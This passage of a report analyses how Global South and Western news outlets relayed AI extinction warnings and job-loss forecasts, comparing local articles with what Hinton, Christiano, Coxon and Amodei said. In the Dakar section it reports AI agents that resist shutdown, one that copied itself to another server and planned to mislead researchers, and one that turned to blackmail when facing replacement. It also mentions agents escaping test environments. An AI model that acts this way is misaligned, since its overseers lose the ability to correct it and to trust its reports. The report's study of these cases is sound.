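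### Hope and fear in North and South

These studies focus on harms, so they leave out articles that describe AI only as a benefit. A newspaper that prints one extinction warning among fifty enthusiastic articles leaves readers with a different impression from one that prints it among ten articles about layoffs and surveillance.

Bárbara María Farías Mota studied the overall tone of newspaper coverage of AI. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), the study covers 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the South. Farías Mota used one program to group articles by the words they share and another to score their wording as positive or negative. The main finding is that newspapers in the two regions portray AI in fundamentally different ways. Those in the South place more hope in it as a way to develop faster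 and depend less on foreign technology.

*Power, Emotion and AI*, a conference abstract about a corpus of the same size and period, reports that 41.7% of headlines were negative in outlets from the economies that dominate the technology. Those outlets stressed surveillance and the need for regulation. Outlets in dependent economies stressed innovation and development, and 51.5% of their coverage was positive.

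Subtracting one percentage from the other makes no sense, because one is a share of negative headlines and the other a share of positive coverage. The Southern outlets could have run almost as many negative articles as positive ones if very few were neutral. A real difference in mood is still likely, because the abstract describes the prevailing emotions as fear and distrust in the dominant economies and anticipation in the dependent ones.

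Tone scores are also a crude measure of extinction coverage. A program that reacts to wording will probably rate "AI finds new treatment for deadly cancer" as more negative than it is. It will rate an article about mass layoffs as at least as negative as one about the end of humanity. The difference in tone is therefore compatible with any amount of extinction coverage in the South, though a press that is more positive does seem less likely to dwell on extinction.

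The largest topics in the corpus were the impact of social media (16%), the digital economy (12.5%) and the rivalry between China and the United States (11.4%). These figures describe articles about AI and politics, not AI in general. Loss of control was not among the three largest topics, even though demands for international limits on AI ought to appear in such articles. China and the United States build most frontier AI, but a reader can follow their rivalry for years as a story about trade and military power without learning that some of the builders are afraid of what they are building.

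According to the abstract, the mood differs because countries that control the technology are in a position to be sceptical, while countries that lack it want to catch up. This is reasonable, but evidence from twelve newspapers isn't enough to rule out simpler explanations. For example, some African AI news consists of company announcements, which are positive wherever they appear.

Ittefaq, Zain and colleagues (2025) also compared newspapers from the Global North and South, and identified nine frames in the AI coverage of twelve newspapers, one from each of twelve countries. Frames are closer than harm categories to what a reader remembers, because they capture a report's main point rather than everything it mentions. But with only one newspaper per country, a difference between two countries could again be just a difference between two newsrooms.

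Farías Mota's study also shows why the share of coverage given to a risk can mislead on its own. The twelve newspapers' coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release in 2022. If extinction warnings had kept a constant share of that coverage, their number would also have grown more than sixfold.

### Brazil, Pakistan and the Spanish-language press

The 27-country study includes no South American countries, but João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's leading newspapers, with The New York Times and the Dutch De Volkskrant. Their comparison covers June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers commonly likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and that existential fears appeared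 in these comparisons.

So a large newspaper in the Global South carried the theme, in much the same terms as newspapers in New York and Amsterdam. Magalhães and Smit studied how journalists wrote rather than how often they mentioned each risk, so their work has no Brazilian figure to compare with the 7.24%. Also, a comparison with nuclear weapons may express fear that everyone will die, a wish for treaties and inspections, or only the belief that the country with the best AI will dominate the others.

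Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers presented AI's advance as unavoidable but its outcome as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who reject the way companies are introducing AI. This portrayal could also weaken the researchers' warnings, because a reader who believes that nobody can stop AI may accept that it is dangerous and still see no point in a pause.

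Pakistani columnists were calmer, ranging from optimistic to cautious in their columns on AI in three English-language dailies, Dawn, Pakistan Today and The Nation, between January 2023 and January 2024. They most often weighed AI's risks against its rewards or discussed its role in education, and next most often its role in the legal system. The columnists are a small and unusually educated group writing for readers much like themselves, though those readers include many officials.

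Language may matter as much as region. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), which compares English- and Spanish-language coverage, notes that news agencies' reports circulate in both languages but that the emphasis often differs. The researchers attribute this partly to different labour markets and regulations, and partly to the biggest technology companies being based in the Global North. If they are right, English-only samples will tend to make the world's coverage look more uniform than it is.

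There is little comparable evidence for the Arab world and Southeast Asia. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* compares Al Jazeera English and Singapore's CNA with CNN, but the first two are English-language international outlets based in rich countries, so they are a poor guide to the Arabic press in Cairo or the Indonesian press in Jakarta.

### Figures for 2025 and 2026

The academic counts end in 2024 or earlier, before the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and the warnings of 2026. More recent figures come from CARMA, a media-monitoring company based in Dubai. Its study *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 12,000 articles that 500 major outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. CARMA offers the study to public relations managers, who want to know how the press treats AI products and companies, so its categories are less useful for measuring extinction warnings.

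According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, CARMA classed 57% of the 2025 coverage as positive. Nearly 60% of European coverage presented AI's risks as medium or high impact, compared with around 40% in Africa and in the Middle East and North Africa. Farías Mota, using different outlets and a different method, also found the South more hopeful.

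It fits less well with the 27-country study, in which the Middle East matched Europe at about 9% for existential risks. Israeli outlets may be the reason. They had the highest share of AI-safety articles in the six-country study, at 21.4%, and they publish plenty of English text that a search could find. If they made up much of the Middle Eastern sample, the 9% is weak evidence about newspapers in Egypt or Jordan.

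CARMA also found that loss of human control became more prominent during 2025 and was the leading reason for distrust in media coverage. This is compatible with the low figures for existential risk, because only 13% of the 2025 coverage was negative. If loss of control was the main theme in a quarter of that, it would account for about 3% of all AI coverage and could still be the most common concern. "Loss of human control" is probably also a broader category than existential risk. It could include a bank that lets software refuse loans without a human check, as well as a system that nobody can switch off.

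AI news in 2025 gave far more space to business leaders' plans than to anyone's warnings. Job losses got less attention than their importance to readers might suggest. Articles about businesses adopting AI outnumbered those about disruption to workers by nearly ten to one. Chief executives were the most visible commentators, appearing in more than a tenth of articles, and the most consistently positive.

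Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) reports that positive coverage then fell quickly to 47%, while negative coverage more than doubled, from 13% to 28%. These figures come from another 6,006 articles, published from January to June 2026. The trade magazine calls positive stories the majority, but at 47% they are only the largest group.

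Some of the change may come from CARMA expanding its sample from 37 markets to 45, but the ten-point drop in optimism and fifteen-point rise in negative coverage are probably too large for that to explain fully. Journalists wrote more about national security, export controls, competition over computer chips and who should control AI. Cybercrime, misinformation and job losses were among the most prominent concerns.

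Extinction does not appear in that list. Anthropic's share of the attention that AI companies received rose from 4% to 17%, which CARMA attributes to the company's public disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls. The rise does not necessarily mean that its leaders' warnings were getting through. The disputes did draw attention to Anthropic's position on safety, but a reader could follow them closely and still learn more about US politics than about loss of control.

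Marketing-Interactive gives no separate figures for Africa or India in 2026, so the worldwide turn towards scepticism may have been weaker or later there. The data also stop at the end of June. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July and Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and both probably led to more articles about loss of control in most countries with an English-language press. How much they changed the topic's share of the news in Lagos or Delhi also depends on how many product launches, investment deals and exam-cheating scandals the same newspapers covered in those months.

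## How warnings of extinction change between the original and the local report

Comparing a local report with the original shows whether readers get the warning the scientist gave, whereas counting articles shows only how often newspapers mention extinction. The comparison covers six points: who is speaking and with what standing, what they claim, how likely they think it is, how soon it could happen, what they want people to do, and what it means for the reader's own country.

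Four reports from 2026 allow at least part of this comparison. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reproduces an opinion piece about a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, which Alioune Ba wrote in June for the Dakar daily Sud Quotidien. In November, Noude (2026), in *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde*, reported in Benin's La Nouvelle Tribune that Hinton had passed on a warning from a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, Johnson (2026) covered the story in *AI Could Kill Us All* for the website AIBase Nigeria, and India's Open Magazine covered it in *‘AI could kill us all’*.

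Four reports illustrate how a warning can change but are too few to show how often each change happens. Nobody seems to have published a systematic study that follows the same warnings into a large sample of African or other Southern outlets and records the differences. Existing content analyses count topics and tone, so they would classify an article that turned a 10% risk into a certainty the same way as one that reported the risk correctly.

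The table's entries for Johnson cover only the headline and summary, which are all that many people see when someone shares a link. For the Beninese report, the closest thing to an original is the speakers' words as Noude quotes them in French. A dash marks a point outside the comparison.

| Point | Ba in Sud Quotidien, via allAfrica | Noude in La Nouvelle Tribune | Johnson on AIBase Nigeria | Open Magazine |
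|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and standing | Hinton, with an exaggerated career in industry | Hinton in the headline, though the forecast is Paul Christiano's | An unnamed former Anthropic researcher | Jacob Coxon, with his age and both employers |
| Claim | Same argument, under a headline about the end of humanity | Same claim, with Christiano's definition of a takeover | AI could kill everybody, as the researcher's own forecast | AI could kill everybody, as a belief held inside the laboratories |
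| Probability or hedge | No "may" in the opening line; an added 10–20% | A coin toss, with its condition; two older estimates added | "Could" | "Could"; a colleague's personal estimate of over 10% added |
| Time horizon | Thirty years, added with the percentage | 18 months, three years and thirty years, for different claims | None | End of the decade; ten years for the colleague's estimate |
| Remedy | – | None | None | – |
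| Local consequence | – | None | None | – |

### Hinton's lecture in Dakar

Hinton opened his lecture with the words "If you sleep well tonight, you may not have understood this lecture", according to Mindplex's *Geoffrey Hinton on AI intelligence and superintelligence* (2025). Ba's French version drops the "may", turning Hinton's dry joke into a flat statement that anyone who sleeps well has not understood. Ba also has Hinton use the English word "talk" where he said "lecture", a small hint that Ba worked from somebody else's summary and not from the recording.

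The date is also doubtful. Ba puts the lecture on 10 April 2025, a Thursday, but the Royal Institution, the London science charity that hosted Hinton, lists it as part of a series it also calls the Friday Evening Discourses. The institution tries to put recordings online within a couple of months, and this one appeared in August 2025, so a Friday in late spring or summer would fit better. A wrong date would not change the warning, but it would be another sign that the text reached Dakar through intermediaries.

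A more important change concerns the probability of extinction. Under a subheading about "the figure that should keep you awake", Ba writes that Hinton used the second part of the lecture to explain what made him leave Google, and gives Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. Neither Mindplex's summary of the lecture nor *Hinton*, a set of personal notes on what seems to be the same lecture, contains this figure. Noude dates the estimate to December 2024, months before Hinton spoke in London. Ba therefore probably took a real estimate from elsewhere and added it to the lecture, giving a long explanation of neural networks a climax it might otherwise have lacked.

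Hinton's answer is one man's judgement, and the top of its range is twice the bottom, though Ba describes it as precise and documented. Hinton also varies the figure from one occasion to the next, so two journalists can quote him correctly and still give their readers different warnings. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises an interview that July in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. That is a shorter period than thirty years and possibly a milder outcome, since a catastrophe can leave survivors. In April, Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, had presented Hinton's warning to Fortune's readers as one about AI taking control.

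Ba adds that no airline would keep flying its planes if its engineers saw a 15% chance of a crash in the next thirty years. The 15% is the middle of Hinton's range. The comparison is effective, but it makes the estimate look more solid than it is, because aircraft engineers have decades of tests and accident records to draw on, and no such records exist for superintelligent machines. Someone who shares Hinton's fears could fairly reply that an airline would be even less willing to fly a plane whose risk nobody could measure.

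Ba also exaggerates Hinton's career in industry, writing that he spent decades at Google Brain and his whole life inside the laboratories that built the technology, and presenting him as a witness with nothing left to lose. Google Brain only started in 2011, and Hinton left Google in 2023. His biography on the Royal Institution's page is almost entirely about his time at universities. The same page lists a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, so his credentials didn't need exaggerating. But a confession from an industry insider makes a better story than a professor changing his mind, and some readers will find the insider easier to believe.

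The local reports preserved the reasoning much better than the numbers. Ba explains that an AI agent with a complicated task must set itself smaller goals, and that gaining control and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any task, so an agent needs no malice to resist its owners. Ba also conveys Hinton's point that AI is digitally immortal because people can copy a model's learned connections onto new hardware, while a brain's knowledge dies with the brain. Mindplex reports the same arguments. Readers who want to know why a serious scientist is afraid will learn far more from Ba's piece than from a short news item that gives only the percentage.

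Ba's French account of one experiment matches the wording in *Hinton* almost exactly. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, let an AI agent believe that it was about to be replaced, and the agent copied itself to another server. In the notes it wrote before answering the researchers, it reasoned that "the best approach is to be vague and redirect their attention". Ba then generalises from this one test of one agent, concluding that "these machines" lie to avoid being switched off.

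Ba adds a more recent example, dated to 2026, in which Anthropic's researchers ran simulations and an agent turned to blackmail after learning from company email that it would be replaced. Digital Watch reports that Hinton was talking about this kind of blackmail in July 2025, so Ba's date is probably wrong or refers to a repeat of the experiment. Ba makes clear that this example is more recent than the lecture, but does not make that clear for the 10 to 20% figure.

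The headline, which translates as "Hinton warns of the end of humanity", has no hedge, but the text below it does: "It is not a certainty. It is a risk." Headlines often omit such qualifications, and a reader who finishes the article will find most of what this one left out.

The label marking the piece as opinion is harder to recover. allAfrica prints the word "tribune", French for an opinion piece, above Ba's name. Dakaractu, a Senegalese news site, ran the same text as *INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE* in its "Texto" section, although it has a separate section for contributions, and put no opinion label at the top. So a lecture became an opinion piece, which then came to look like news, without anyone changing a sentence. A researcher coding Senegalese news about AI could easily count the airline comparison as reporting.

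### A coin toss in Benin

Noude's report is only three paragraphs long, yet it keeps more of the original caution than Ba's essay does. Its forecast comes from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Christiano warned an audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room would be an accident involving AI. He defines a takeover as AI systems, instead of humans, deciding what happens on Earth. He thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly even if nobody intervenes and the laboratories build as fast as they can.

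Noude's readers got all of this, including Christiano's condition that nobody tries to slow the laboratories down, which would have been the easiest part to cut. Without it, the report could have run a stronger but false headline, such as "Coin toss for humanity, says OpenAI board member". Noude also tells readers that the projection is a subjective estimate.

The main speaker changed. In the headline, the "godfather" of AI, Hinton, warns of a risk of loss of control. Hinton did give a warning, but he was largely passing on Christiano's. He had been going to Christiano's lectures, found it terrifying that this might happen within 18 months, and planned to repeat the message to a group of government leaders that Friday. Most readers in Cotonou have presumably never heard of Christiano, so it makes sense to lead with a Nobel laureate. But readers may think that two eminent scientists independently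 reached the same forecast, when in fact Hinton became frightened after listening to Christiano.

It also hides the most unusual part of the story. Hinton has been warning about AI since 2023 and no longer works for a company that builds it, while Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls one of the leading laboratories. A warning from someone in that position is arguably bigger news than another from Hinton.

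The time horizons are confusing, though each is probably correct. Noude's first sentence mentions a possible takeover within three years, while Hinton's quotation mentions 18 months. The last paragraph gives two older estimates, Christiano's from September of a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years, and Hinton's of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. Because the percentages look alike, a quick reader could conclude that the two men agree.

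The two estimates were far apart. If the risk is the same every year, 15% over three years is about 5% a year, while 10 to 20% over thirty years is less than 1% a year. The real risk is unlikely to be that constant, and a loss of control might not kill everybody, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. But the arithmetic shows why leaving out the time horizon can change a warning as much as leaving out the percentage.

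In the opening sentence, Noude writes of a possible "prise de contrôle de l'IA", which can mean either that AI takes control or that somebody takes control of AI. Christiano's quotation further down is clear because it uses "par l'IA" (by AI). The French version keeps small hedges, such as the "sort of" in Hinton's remark that Christiano "sort of" says this could happen, which becomes "en quelque sorte".

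Ten days earlier, the French technology site Clubic had published a different warning from Hinton. In *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, Loupia (2026) reported that Hinton wondered whether humanity should have developed AI at all, and that he expected a "Chernobyl" of AI that year or the next, in the form of a giant failure of the electricity supply or the banks. Clubic's version also included Hinton's proposed remedy, which was for somebody to check models before companies release them.

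Noude's report has no such demand. Readers learn that Hinton will speak to government leaders, but not what he will ask them to do. The two articles cover different remarks, so it isn't clear whether Noude left out a remedy or had none to report. Christiano thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even under realistic policies. The only hint of what might help is in his condition, which Noude kept and which implies that the laboratories should not build as fast as they can.

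### One resignation in Nigeria, India and the West

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a seven-paragraph post on X. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of irresponsibly racing to build superintelligence that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), an American newsletter, quotes the beginning of the post. By the next day the post had 104 million views, so a journalist in Lagos or Mumbai could find it without a news agency.

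Most headlines used a different part of the post. According to Open Magazine, Coxon wrote that people who build advanced AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. After three years in two laboratories, he was well placed to report what his colleagues think. Shortening this to "AI could kill us all" turns it into his own forecast, on which a 27-year-old researcher has less authority. A sceptical reader can dismiss that forecast more easily than his testimony about the people building the technology, particularly since one of them soon confirmed it in public.

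The Nigerian version removed the most detail. Johnson's headline, "'AI Could Kill Us All': Ex-Researcher Sounds Alarm on Tech's Future", gives no name, company or date, though it keeps the word "could", as every version of the headline does. The summary identifies the speaker as a former Anthropic researcher and adds that the race towards advanced AI is outpacing safety measures. This keeps the cause of the danger but softens the blame, because Coxon accused two companies of irresponsibility and the summary instead describes a race across the industry.

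American coverage was alarming too, so the alarm shouldn't be put down to Nigerian sensationalism. *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), from the American entertainment site Comic Sands, had a more frightening headline than Johnson's article, mentioned the end of the decade in that headline, and called the warning an "alarming rant". It appeared a day after Johnson's article, so the Nigerian site can't have copied it. Both writers probably chose the most quotable line in a post that many people were already sharing.

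The Indian reports differ from each other as much as they differ from the Nigerian one. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Kanchwala's report in Mumbai's Free Press Journal, has a headline nearly as alarming as the American one. But Kanchwala's summary includes Coxon's call for more coordination across the industry and an end to companies settling safety questions among themselves. Johnson's summary has no remedy, perhaps only because it is much shorter.

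Open Magazine was the most careful. Its article names Coxon, keeps his end-of-decade timeframe, and explains that he feared future systems that could improve themselves, act with growing independence and gain access to real-world resources, rather than today's chatbots. The article also reports his claim that some executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they admit in public, and points out that nobody can independently verify it.

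The magazine also added a second source. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that researchers there do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The article stresses that this is his personal estimate, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Indian readers therefore got a probability that Coxon's own warning seems not to have contained. However, Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, while Coxon's warning referred to the end of the decade, which was about four years away.

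Even here, the description that Open Magazine supplies to search engines is less accurate than the article itself. According to the description, some experts "privately fear a double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade. But Hubinger gave his figure publicly, and the private fears, which nobody could verify, had no figure attached. Combining the two claims produced a secret estimate that appears nowhere in the article.

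Western writers also exaggerated the story. Hopkins described Hubinger as Coxon's "safety chief", which suggests a boss siding with a former subordinate, although Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads a different kind of research. By 11 September, people in France were writing opinion pieces about the resignation. The title of *Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), published on AgoraVox, a site for articles by members of the public, is a question about the probability of human extinction at which Frankenstein will stop. The reference to Frankenstein is new, but the title preserves the idea of a probability better than most of the news headlines did.

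### Changes by agencies and translators

A local outlet can also pass on a change somebody else made. In March 2023 the Ghanaian site Yen ran an AFP story on critics of the pause letter. The story calls it "Musk's AI letter", although Elon Musk was only one of many signers, including leading AI scientists.

The nickname presents Musk, a businessman, as the letter's main speaker and hides the scientists who signed it. Readers may then trust or ignore the letter because of their opinion of Musk, when they should be judging the scientists. But the story came from a news agency, and any subscriber in Europe could also have printed it, so it isn't evidence of how Ghanaian journalists see the matter. Headlines in the West, India and Turkey similarly presented Prince Harry and Meghan as the main speakers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

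An example from Senegal shows how translation can introduce errors. On 7 September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights warned that advanced AI could be an existential risk. Ndongo (2026) covered the warning for Le Soleil, the state-owned daily in Dakar, in *L’IA avancée peut représenter un « risque existentiel pour l’humanité », alerte l’ONU*. In the article's first sentence, the High Commissioner gives his warning "en seconde période (7)", which is French for "in the second half", as in a football match, followed by a stray number.

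The likely explanation is a machine translation from Portuguese. Monday in Portuguese is "segunda-feira", and "segunda" also means "second". The 7th was a Monday, and Brazilian newspapers usually put the date in brackets after the weekday. The next sentence fits this explanation, because it describes "a person" who escapes from a test environment or who "sings", where the High Commissioner was presumably talking about an AI system that escapes or blackmails people. In French, to blackmail somebody is "faire chanter", literally to make them sing, and the Portuguese verb "chantagear" looks similar enough to "chanter" that a program could mistranslate it.

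Le Soleil's readers still got the phrase "existential risk to humanity" and the call for rapid governance of AI, but they lost the evidence about escapes from test environments and attempts at blackmail. That evidence is among the most concrete offered for taking the warning seriously, and readers can't infer it from a sentence about a singing person.

Ndongo's headline attributes the High Commissioner's warning to the UN as a whole, and the text says the High Commissioner confirmed the danger. Johnson's site, AIBase Nigeria, ran the same news that day under a headline that credits only the "UN rights chief" and uses the words "warns" and "could". The Nigerian headline is more accurate because the High Commissioner heads one office and cannot commit the member states. Ndongo's headline could lead readers to think that governments have endorsed the extinction claim.

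### Remedies, local lessons and the gap in Latin America

Whether an article keeps a remedy seems to depend more on the writer than on the region. Kanchwala and Ndongo kept one in Mumbai and Dakar, as Loupia did in France. Noude's article and Johnson's summary have none. An extinction warning without a remedy gives readers little to do except worry or ignore it, so leaving out the remedy may matter more than leaving out a percentage. The omission is also harder to notice, because an article about a danger feels complete without a remedy.

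Neither Noude's report nor Johnson's headline and summary adds a local lesson, the change one would most expect. Noude doesn't identify the government leaders whom Hinton planned to address, so readers in Benin can't tell whether any African government would hear the message. The site that published Johnson's article, at least that week, presented the danger as foreign news while promoting opportunities in Nigeria. It put the article in a section called "Global AI Updates", beside promotions for a $100,000 science prize for a healthcare AI project, training in Hausa for women and girls, and a list of ten AI investment opportunities in Nigeria.

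One practical reason the lesson is missing is that if AI kills everybody, it kills Nigerians in the same way as Canadians, so a reporter has no local version of the event to describe. The local angle would have to come from the remedy, such as whether Abuja would support checks on models before release. A writer who leaves out the remedy also loses the easiest way to make the story local.

For Latin America, the best evidence covers which AI stories circulate, not how individual warnings change. Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* presents research from 2024 on public debate in Brazil, El Salvador, India, Sudan and Turkey. It identifies three narratives in Brazil, all about regulation. The left-wing government and parts of civil society wanted the country to lead the world in regulating new technology. The conservative Liberal Party wanted rules that would help business, and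 the neoliberal right argued that rules would hold back innovation. The research found no important narrative about AI in El Salvador.

Extinction is missing from the narratives they list for all five countries, although they mention existential fears as a common theme in the United States. Brazilians may still have heard the warnings. Folha de S.Paulo had already reported existential fears in 2023, and the project studied how people talk about data and government, so it could easily have missed a theme that belongs in the science pages. Still, the absence suggests how a Brazilian editor might adapt a warning like Coxon's. With an AI bill before Congress, the obvious local angle would be whether his resignation strengthens the case for passing it.

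## How warnings about jobs and education become advice to learn skills

Local journalists have much more to add to a warning about jobs than to one about human extinction, which has no local angle. Most of their readers have a job or want one, and many have children at school. Journalists often add advice, such as learning to use AI or becoming a plumber. A forecast meant largely for governments can then become guidance for individual readers.

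### What Amodei and Hinton said about jobs

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) reported that he thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was referring to jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting, and he wanted the US government and other AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" the danger. He suggested a "token tax" as one remedy, under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution.

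Amodei has reworded the forecast several times since. In his January 2026 essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he kept the 50% figure and the range of one to five years, but wrote that AI would "disrupt" the jobs, which means many of them could still survive. The five-year period also restarted, which moved the latest date from 2030 to 2031.

In May 2026 Amodei was more hopeful, and Lichtenberg (2026) called this a new narrative in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. Amodei suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will grow to fill their working day. A month later he again warned that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology. His proposals that month included better data on displaced workers, incentives for companies to keep staff, and a universal basic income if demand for labour fell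 permanently (Fortune, 2026). The money for that income could come from AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Journalists can therefore quote Amodei accurately and still give readers very different outlooks, depending on which month's statements they use.

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has found no material effect of AI on US unemployment so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude against workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not risen faster in the first group, but employers had become slower to hire young people for the jobs that AI affects most. That slowdown could be the early stage of Amodei's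 scenario or an ordinary period of adjustment.

Geoffrey Hinton said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 that "for mundane intellectual labor, AI is just going to replace everybody," in a passage quoted by Entrepreneur. He meant that one person with an AI assistant would do the work of ten. He gave no percentage or date. He named paralegals as vulnerable and said he would be "terrified" to work in a call centre. Burleigh (2025) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* that Hinton made an exception for health care, though even there he expected only the very skilled to keep their jobs.

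He also doubted the usual reassurance that new work will appear, asking, "What new jobs is it going to create?" (quoted in Allwork.Space, 2025). If no one can say what those jobs would be, retraining may not help people find work.

### The warnings in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and India

News Ghana's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Halve Entry-Level Office Jobs* reports Amodei's warning almost intact. It gives his job-loss figure, his unemployment range and the kinds of office work he had in mind, and it keeps his complaint that governments are unprepared. The only small loss is that "one to five years" becomes "within five years", which hides the possibility that the shock could come in as little as a year.

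*AI job loss fears overstated, experts push back on Anthropic CEO warning* (Ojoko, 2026), published by the Nigerian business site Nairametrics, introduces the forecast in its headline and first sentence through experts who dispute it. The article happened to appear on 5 May, the same day Fortune reported Amodei's softer version from New York, so Nigerian readers saw experts dispute a position he was already modifying.

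Indian coverage can also include the policy proposed alongside a warning. Business Today (2026) reported both Amodei's fear of lasting job losses and his proposal for regular cash payments to people whether or not they have a job.

Hinton's warning was easier to turn into advice because he had given career advice himself. He said AI will take a long time to match human hands, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". In South Africa, East Coast Radio's article *Godfather of AI reveals the one job* presented this as the job he would tell his children to do. The article, by a lifestyle reporter, opens by asking whether readers should take up plumbing to protect their careers. It mentions that AI could soon cause many job losses, but the headline covers only the career advice.

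*The Godfather of AI reveals which jobs are safest*, from Nigeria's News Express, is a Business Insider story with a local headline, and a note at the end says the site "rejigged" the headline. The new headline promises "the one job that cannot be replaced by AI". Hinton made a much weaker claim, a bet about how long robots would need to do that job. The article still reports, further down, that one worker may replace ten and that this will mean mass firings in many industries.

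The Indian reports kept more of Hinton's argument. NDTV included his doubt about new jobs and added figures on falling graduate recruitment at large technology companies. Goreja (2025), in *Automation will replace white-collar jobs; manual trades safe*, told Business Standard readers that call-centre operators were among the most vulnerable, which matters a great deal in India. The headline called manual trades "safe", again stronger than Hinton's wording, and called him the "Father of AI" instead of the godfather.

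Whether a story keeps the policy proposals probably depends more on what the speaker said than on whether the outlet is African or Indian. Amodei proposed a tax that journalists could report, while Hinton suggested plumbing as a career. The Nigerian site NigerianEye, which runs on a free blogging service, covered a similar warning from Bill Gates, who is not an AI researcher. Its *Bill Gates Warns* (2026) kept his call for new national and international institutions, along with his forecast that many entry- and mid-level jobs would disappear for good and his worry about young people.

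Warnings from international institutions get a local angle more readily. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that AI could "augment, downgrade or eliminate" about 40% of jobs worldwide. Premium Times' agency report, *AI to affect 40% of global jobs* (2026), kept the global scope and all three verbs. But the Vanguard headline of Ayobami's *AI* (2026) included "jobs crisis in Nigeria, others", and Leadership's report, also on allAfrica as *Nigeria* (2026), opened with young people struggling to find a first job. Both angles are reasonable in a country with so many young job-seekers. But readers may take the 40% as the share of jobs that AI will destroy, when it includes jobs that AI will make easier or better paid.

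### "Skills as survival"

On social media the advice often circulates without any forecast. SimPPL's study of posts on X, which also covered the media accounts that relay AI announcements, includes a case study of this advice called "Skills as survival". The message that people must learn a tech skill spread widely in all five countries, but the posts contained little about which skills to learn or which employers would pay for them. Posts about skills, education and jobs drew between 14 and 29 million interactions a month.

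That is a lot of interest, but the figure counts interactions rather than people, and one keen user can produce hundreds of them. It also doesn't show that the researchers' warnings caused the posts. Influencers and training companies were telling young Africans to learn to code years before Amodei spoke to Axios, and anyone who sells courses has a reason to repeat the message whatever happens in AI. It is safer to conclude that people were already giving this advice when the warnings arrived.

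Newspaper columnists give a more thoughtful version. Sonny Iroche's *EMPLOYMENT IN THE AGE OF AI* (2026), published in THISDAY's "Life & Style" section, starts from Jensen Huang's reported advice to new graduates to become exceptionally good at using AI. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, so he gains if graduates follow this advice. Iroche adds that knowing how to use a chatbot doesn't guarantee anyone a job. He suggests that students build a portfolio by solving a real problem, such as organising a small shop's stock, and he also wants institutions to prepare for disruption with retraining and redesigned jobs.

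In a Daily Trust column that allAfrica (2026) republished, Timi Olubiyi describes how a machine at a Nigerian bank replaced his expired card without any help from staff. He worries less about robots taking existing jobs than about companies never creating new ones. He gives the example of a supermarket chain expanding within Lagos, which once needed cashiers, clerks and supervisors for each branch and may soon need far fewer. He recommends retraining for bank staff and more technical and vocational education.

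### Is advice a reasonable substitute for policy?

There is a good case for this shift to advice about skills. Amodei's remedies depend on a government that can tax AI companies, and most of these are American or Chinese. Ghana can't fund a basic income from the profits of a company in San Francisco unless the United States agrees to share the revenue. Many countries also lack the means to deliver payments. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. Most of the framework's detailed proposals, such as longer unemployment insurance and easier transfer of professional licences between states, are for the US.

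Informal work also helps explain why these warnings become advice to learn skills. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse one, so it needs a record of both wages. A tailor in Surulere, one of Olubiyi's examples, has no payslip but can already use a chatbot to write an advertisement. Africa's population is also young, and Nanjira Sambuli notes in an essay on common stories about skills and jobs in Africa that people debating policy want to know how to make this a strength. Many Africans affected by AI will be looking for a first job rather than losing one, and they need some kind of training in any case.

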